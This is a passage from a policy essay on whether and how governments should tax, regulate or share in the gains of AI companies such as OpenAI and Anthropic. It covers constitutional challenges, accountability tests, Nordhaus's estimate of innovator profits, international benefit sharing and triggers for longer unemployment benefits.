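Sanders's bill tries to stop companies from moving abroad to escape the tax. A foreign company that bought an American AI firm would count as American if the firm's former shareholders owned more than half of the buyer. It would also count as American if its managers mostly worked in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income were there. A company with substantial business in its new home country could still escape the tax.

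The rule covers companies that move abroad, but not people who leave them to start new ones. If OpenAI's best researchers resigned and started a lab in London, the rule wouldn't apply because they wouldn't be taking over OpenAI's business. The bill's definition of an AI company isn't limited to American ones, but Congress would struggle to make a British or Taiwanese company issue shares to the US Treasury, so founders would have a strong reason to start their next company abroad. Many would still want American customers, investors and data centres, and they might not leave to avoid a tax much lower than 50%.

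Companies would probably go to court before they left. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax other than an income tax among the states by population, which would make a tax on owning shares almost unworkable. Sanders's bill therefore calls its tax an excise, meaning a tax on an activity. In *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911), the Supreme Court upheld a federal corporate tax as an excise on doing business as a corporation. But that tax was 1% of income, and judges may decide that a tax of half a company's shares is not an excise. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court upheld a one-time tax on foreign profits and deliberately left open whether Congress may tax wealth.

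Opponents could also argue that the bill takes private property without the compensation the Constitution requires. Courts rarely accept this argument against a tax. However, in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers when it made them hand over part of their crop. AI companies would argue that handing over shares is like handing over raisins, and Sanders's side would reply that the raisin programme was not a tax. Because the outcome is uncertain, a government that needs dependable revenue would be safer with an ordinary tax on profits.

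### Public support, and the people left out

In a July 2026 survey, 69% of Americans supported forcing AI companies to give half of their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). A single survey on a new proposal is weak evidence of how people would vote after a long campaign against it. Many Americans own Nvidia or Alphabet shares through retirement accounts, and opponents would tell them that the transfer would halve those holdings. Most households would probably still come out ahead, because the richest tenth own nearly 90% of the shares held by American households.

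People in other countries would get nothing from Sanders's dividend, although his bill attributes AI's value to "humanity's collective intelligence" and declares that the wealth must benefit humanity. If the fund split its $350 billion a year among everyone on Earth, each person would receive about $42.

Kenya can't make OpenAI issue shares, so taxation is the only one of the three routes it can take alone. It already charges 16% value-added tax on digital services from abroad, or $3.20 on a $20 monthly subscription, though Kenyan customers may end up paying it. A special tax on American AI companies could raise more, but in August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs on countries that impose special taxes on American technology firms.

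## When does public governance become necessary?

A government can tax AI companies or take shares in them, but that doesn't show that it should. OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised to give away a great deal. Someone who wants public authorities to decide who benefits from AI needs a reason to prefer them, and a common one goes like this:

1. Some decisions about AI's benefits affect people who cannot refuse them.
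2. Such decisions need an authority that those people can hold to account.
3. A private lab is not such an authority.

If all three premises are true, someone other than the lab should make or supervise those decisions. That doesn't make every government suitable, since a government can be as unaccountable as the lab to people who live elsewhere.

### Which decisions can people not refuse?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, describe the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The forceps could save mothers and babies in difficult births, but the family kept them secret for generations to protect their business. Women in labour couldn't refuse that decision, and most of them never knew about it.

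A lab that hid a medical discovery would put patients in the same position. Most lab decisions are different, because a customer who dislikes ChatGPT's price can switch to Gemini or use neither.

People have less choice when someone else uses AI on them. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) gives the examples of bail, welfare and loans. Gabriel builds on the philosopher John Rawls, who applied principles of justice to a society's "basic structure", the main institutions that distribute rights and opportunities. Gabriel argues that these principles also apply to AI systems that profoundly affect people's life chances or influence whether inequality builds up over time. Using AI in some public settings then requires reasons that the public could accept, and a company's private goals are not enough.

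A defendant can't take a bail hearing to a competing court. But the court decides to use the software, so Gabriel's argument applies more directly to courts, banks and welfare offices than to OpenAI. It applies to a lab when the lab's choices shape many such institutions at once. Labs can also affect people who buy nothing from them, such as a translator who loses work to a chatbot. The premise is true, but it covers only a small part of what labs decide.

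### Do those people need a say?

Volvo made a much better choice than the Chamberlens. In 1959 its engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let every other carmaker use the patent for free. No public authority ordered this, and drivers had no say in the decision. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology, but they distinguish that claim from a right to help govern it. They care more about whether people get the benefit than about who provides it.

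Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) think a person is unfree whenever someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to AI companies, which can influence what people do and think without those people having comparable power over them. The idea fits the Volvo case poorly, though, because a company that keeps a patent to itself doesn't control drivers as a master controls a slave.

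In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) offers a more useful criterion, calling for democratic authority over "governing" power, which is the power to set and enforce the rules of a shared institution or community. He argues that whoever governs should pursue good ends, follow fair procedures and have authority from the people they govern. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, often seems to him to meet the first two conditions, but it fails the third because Facebook created it unilaterally.

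By that standard, a lab governs when it decides which hospitals and power companies may use a model that finds flaws in software, but not when it chooses between two charities. The second premise is therefore convincing when a lab sets general rules but weak when it makes individual gifts.

People can also have a say without voting. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that citizens should deliberate on the data and objectives of AI systems. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) instead emphasises accessible ways to challenge decisions, with impartial review and a remedy. An appeal process like this would probably help a scientist whom OpenAI has refused access more than a vote would.

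### Is a lab accountable?

Anthropic has explained its values in more detail than most companies. In January 2026 it published a 79-page "constitution" that describes how its model Claude should behave and why. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) admires the document but argues that publishing it doesn't make Anthropic accountable to the people it affects.

In 2023, Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution, and their version overlapped with the company's by roughly 50%. A model trained on the public version showed less bias than one trained on the company's and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution doesn't mention this experiment. The result suggests that public input is practical, although a thousand Americans couldn't represent users in Kenya.

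*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: information, debate and judgment. Somebody outside the lab has to learn what it did, question the lab about it and be able to impose consequences. OpenAI's safety decisions partly meet these conditions, because California's attorney general can question its staff and take the company to court. Its pricing decisions hardly meet them, because a patient or hospital has no forum in which to challenge a price.

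Customers can hold a lab to account by leaving. That protects them fairly well when several labs sell similar models, but it doesn't help anyone who was never a customer. OpenAI states in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that choices about AI's benefits "should not be made by technology companies alone".

### Five tests

Five tests can help identify the decisions that need public governance. Each one justifies a different remedy, so they don't add up to a score.

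| Test | What it would justify | OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's gains rival public budgets | Taxation | Not yet |
| People depend on it and have no good substitute | Regulation of access and prices, or public ownership if that fails | No for most users, possibly yes for restricted models |
| Nobody can enforce its promises | Stronger charity supervision, or a law that makes promises binding | Mostly yes |
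| It profits from its own distribution choices | Charity supervision that puts independent people in charge | Yes at OpenAI, partly at Anthropic |
| Its mistakes would be hard to reverse | Regulation before the decision takes effect | Yes for a few decisions |

Profit measures a lab's gains better than revenue does, because labs spend much of their revenue on computing. Suppose the threshold is 1% of US federal spending, or about $70 billion a year. Neither OpenAI, which made a large loss in 2025, nor Anthropic, whose adjusted operating profit is around $7.4 billion a year, comes close. Alphabet and Nvidia are well past the threshold, but they already pay tax on their profits. Labs are much larger relative to poorer countries, and Anthropic's profit exceeds the Rwandan government's annual budget of roughly $5 billion.

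Most users don't yet depend on a single lab. When Anthropic switched off Fable for 19 days in June, its customers could turn to other companies. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels quotes OpenAI's view that people shouldn't need access to the most powerful models to take part in the AI economy. That is reasonable for someone who drafts letters, but less so for engineers who protect a power grid from attackers with a stronger model. A regulator could require labs to serve every qualified applicant on fair terms, as electricity companies must. Public ownership would make sense only if a lab could defeat such rules by threatening to withdraw its service.

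Today's labs do worst on enforceability. Anthropic's founders could probably abandon their pledges without losing in court, and OpenAI's mission specifies no amounts or dates. This weakness justifies making the promises binding, but not having the state take over the giving. Lawmakers could let a company register a promise with a public office that can enforce it.

Every business profits from its choices about whom to serve, so a conflict of interest matters most when a lab claims to choose on the public's behalf. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also help run the company, whose shares make up most of the foundation's wealth. Anthropic's trustees own no shares, but its founders own shares and hold most of the general vote. The attorneys general could press OpenAI to let people with no stake in the company decide on grants and research into harm. They have no similar power over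 Anthropic, because it isn't a charity.

A lab can lower its prices later, but it can't take back model weights it has published or a cryptographic weakness it has revealed. Irreversible decisions like these justify a review in advance. The distribution of AI's benefits can also become hard to reverse if those who gain first grow rich enough to block later taxes.

### Could competition spread the benefits anyway?

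The economist William Nordhaus provided the best evidence against heavy public governance. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value that innovation created in the United States between 1948 and 2001. If AI follows the same pattern, competition will pass nearly all the benefit to others.

A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can cut its price or keep the saving as extra profit. Nordhaus couldn't track every innovation separately, so he studied how productivity, prices and profits moved together across the economy outside farming. He estimated that innovators at first keep about 7% of the savings they create. He judged that this extra profit then fades by about 20% a year as competitors copy them, while buyers keep the lower prices.

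A simplified version of his calculation treats the saving as permanent and gives less weight to money that arrives later:

share kept = a × r ÷ (r + d)

Here a is the share the innovator keeps at first, d is the rate at which the extra profit fades, and r is the discount rate, the yearly reduction in the weight given to future money. With a discount rate of 9%:

7% × 9 ÷ (9 + 20) ≈ 2.2%

AI prices fit this pattern well. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model that scores about as well as GPT-3.5 on a standard test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Prices for the best models have fallen more slowly, by a fifth between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

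Market shares fit less neatly. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of businesses' spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose to 40% and Google's to 21%. OpenAI lost about a quarter of its share each year, which looks like the rapid fading that Nordhaus described. But three companies still held 88% of the market. American competition officials measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage and adding the results:

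40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770

The smaller companies would add a little more to the score. Officials consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. But the market leader can still change. At third-quarter 2026 rates, Anthropic's total revenue was about $67 billion a year, compared with about $50 billion for OpenAI.

The labs' profits so far are, if anything, lower than Nordhaus's work would suggest, since OpenAI is losing money. Their suppliers are doing much better. Nvidia's profit of about $120 billion in the year to January 2026 was about two thirds of the estimated $183 billion a year that American consumers gain from AI tools. This suggests that a company with a scarce input can keep much more than 2% of the gains. It doesn't refute Nordhaus, because the $183 billion leaves out businesses, other countries and all future gains, and he counted only profits above a normal return.

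OpenAI acknowledged in a policy paper that productivity gains would concentrate in a few firms, including OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. The company therefore doesn't seem to expect competition to spread the gains evenly.

Even if Nordhaus's figure holds for AI, it is an average that doesn't show which buyers gain or what happens to workers who lose their jobs. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that markets can meet people's claims when those people can afford to use a technology. They also note that two billion people lack internet access, and cheap tokens are of little direct use to those people. So Nordhaus's evidence weakens the case for special taxes on labs or public ownership of them, but it has little bearing on whether governments should review irreversible releases or enforce a charity's promises.

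### When governments fail

The economist Harold Demsetz warned in 1969 against comparing a real market with an ideal government. Governments share most of the labs' weaknesses:

| Failure | In a lab | In a government |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Investors demand changes, as OpenAI's did over the profit cap | Companies persuade regulators to keep out competitors |
| Secrecy | Anthropic kept its trust agreement private for years | The US framework for reviewing new models is secret |
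| Short terms | Managers need the next funding round or good quarterly results | Politicians need to win the next election |
| Favouritism | Shareholders and paying customers come first | Citizens come first |

U.S. airline regulation shows how expensive regulatory capture can be. From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly between states, and it let no new company join the major national carriers. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its control and charged much less. An AI licensing agency could protect OpenAI and Anthropic in the same way.

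Governments can also abandon people abroad quickly. The United States ran the world's largest national aid agency, USAID, for more than 60 years, and the Trump administration closed it in 2025. Richer governments bought most of the early Covid vaccines for their own citizens, and by the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. AstraZeneca, a private company, had promised to sell its vaccine without profit during the pandemic.

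A government may also want something that a lab is right to refuse. Abiri describes how, in February 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then named Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

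Abiri concludes that only public institutions can settle how AI is used in war, and that the decision shouldn't depend on one chief executive's moral courage. But in this case, a public institution punished the company that tried to set limits. His argument supports relying on laws, treaties and courts, but it is a poor reason to give officials more discretion.

Charities have matching weaknesses, the four failures Salamon described, so it makes sense to compare labs and governments on each decision. Governments are better at collecting money and enforcing promises because they can compel people. Labs may better serve people abroad whom no politician needs to please.

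### Who speaks for people in other countries?

Most of the people whom OpenAI and Anthropic promise to benefit can't vote in American elections. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five grounds for thinking that everyone has a claim to benefit:

- People have human rights to essentials such as health and education, which technology can help to provide.
- Developers can often do enormous good at a relatively small cost to themselves.
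- It is unfair that a person's place of birth largely determines their prospects.
- Inventors draw on knowledge that people everywhere have built up over centuries.
- The rules of the world economy are unjust, and technology can help make up for that.

The argument from shared knowledge seems especially strong for AI, because labs trained their models on an enormous amount of other people's work. But it doesn't settle how much the labs owe. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think inventors may deserve a larger share than others but have no right to all the benefit. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so the duty he argues for would fall on his own employer.

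One common view is that states have the first duty to protect their residents' rights, and that if a state fails, the duty passes to whoever is most able to help. On this view, a lab would still owe something to people abroad after its own government started taxing it more heavily.

The United Nations has agreed on little that would pay for this. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can inform governments and the dialogue can bring them together, but neither can tax a lab or order it to share anything.

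Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for a global AI fund, financed by voluntary contributions, to help poorer countries build skills and computing capacity. His $3 billion target equals about a day and a half of combined capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

Some researchers favour bargaining over appeals for money. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to offer AI resources and technology to countries that join a safety treaty. It cites a 2025 study of benefit sharing by Claire Dennis and colleagues, who thought leading countries might agree because they want larger markets abroad. A country that hosts data centres could bargain hard under such a treaty, but one that the leading countries don't need would still depend on their goodwill.

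The World Health Organization's members adopted a more specific model in their Pandemic Agreement of May 2025. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the organisation rapid access to 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests they produce, at least half of it donated. The members left the detailed terms to a later annex. A similar agreement for AI could reserve part of each lab's computing capacity for hospitals and researchers in poorer countries. Those countries could then claim that capacity, which they cannot do under a lab's general promise to benefit humanity.

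Rich countries without a leading lab have a similar problem. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) argues that as workers were displaced, Britain would spend more on benefits and collect less income tax, so it would need a levy on the profits that OpenAI or Anthropic makes from British customers but books abroad.

### Acting early or waiting for a trigger

David Collingridge described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, change has become difficult and expensive.

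Some public governance can't wait. A government has to review an irreversible release before it happens, and it can make labs' promises enforceable now without knowing how AI will affect jobs. It can wait longer to impose heavy taxes. A tax with a high profit threshold has this delay built in, because companies owe nothing until their profits exceed the threshold.

Savings accounts also need to open well before people lose their jobs to help them much, because the money takes years to grow. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) argues that the capital accounts it supports should start while unemployment is still normal. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $3,380 in 18 years but only $1,720 in eight.

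OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes a safety net in which cash assistance, training and wage insurance expand automatically once disruption from AI passes a set threshold. The extra help would wind down as the job market recovered, according to AlgeriaTech's *A 13-Page Blueprint for the Intelligence Age*. Because these changes would be automatic, Congress wouldn't have to negotiate a new law during a crisis, and companies would have less opportunity to lobby for delay.

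OpenAI's summary does not specify which measure or threshold to use. OpenAI has since funded several groups to work on related questions, with results due in 2027. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, is designing "livelihood insurance" that would pay out after broad changes in an occupation. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) finds that no existing AI governance framework sets an enforceable economic threshold, so AI systems could all pass their safety checks and still increase inequality together.

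### A trigger for longer unemployment benefits

Anthropic suggests the unemployment rate as the main measure, because people understand it and officials publish it regularly. It ties its proposals to three levels of unemployment: about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks. At about 10%, it would support expanded unemployment insurance and rules that slow the replacement of workers. It wants those rules to cover every firm, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market. Anthropic is in effect conceding that even a well-meaning lab can't manage the replacement of workers alone.

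The choice of trigger makes a large difference to when help arrives. Suppose US unemployment starts at 5%, rises by 0.2 percentage points a month and levels off at 12% after 35 months. The table compares three possible rules, all applied to a three-month average:

| Benefits last longer while unemployment is | Starts | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 points above its low of the past year | Month 4 | Month 46 |
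| At least 6.5%, and 10% higher than one or two years earlier | Month 9 | Month 55 |
| At least 10% | Month 26 | When it falls below 10% |

The half-point rule comes from an indicator that the economist Claudia Sahm proposed for detecting recessions. States can already choose the 6.5% rule under the federal Extended Benefits programme, using their own unemployment rates. The 10% rule follows Anthropic's second level, although Anthropic also wants to reform the existing triggers because they can take effect late and unevenly.

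Waiting for unemployment to reach 10% would delay help by 22 months compared with Sahm's indicator. In that time, about 7.5 million more people would become unemployed. But the two faster rules would end the extra benefits while 12% of the labour force was still out of work. They compare unemployment with its recent level, so after a year or two at 12% they would no longer register an increase. That would be a serious flaw if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers.

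A better rule would start longer benefits quickly and end them slowly. They could begin when unemployment rises half a point above its recent low, and end only when it returns to within half a point of that starting level. The rule would sometimes give a false alarm, as Sahm's indicator did in 2024 when no recession followed, but paying some unemployed people for a few extra months is a much smaller mistake than leaving millions without help for nearly two years.

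The unemployment rate also excludes people who stop looking for work. Suppose five people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed, and three of the 95 with jobs lose them and stop looking. The rate rises only from 5% to 5.2% (5 ÷ 97). Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch participation, wages and labour's share of national income as well. A second trigger could start the same benefits if the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job fell by one percentage point.

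The rule shouldn't require anyone to prove that AI took their job, because a person who loses a job needs the same income whether the cause was software, imports or bad management. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns that OpenAI's plan for help with "industry-specific displacement" could repeat the mistake of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a former federal programme with narrow eligibility rules for workers harmed by foreign trade.

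A company shouldn't supply the figure that determines whether it faces new rules. Labs do know a lot about how businesses use their models, and Anthropic supports requiring labs, including itself, to report such data. Governments sometimes interfere with statistics too. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published a weak jobs report. Congress could reduce that risk by writing the formula into law and checking the bureau's survey against the states' own records of benefit claims.
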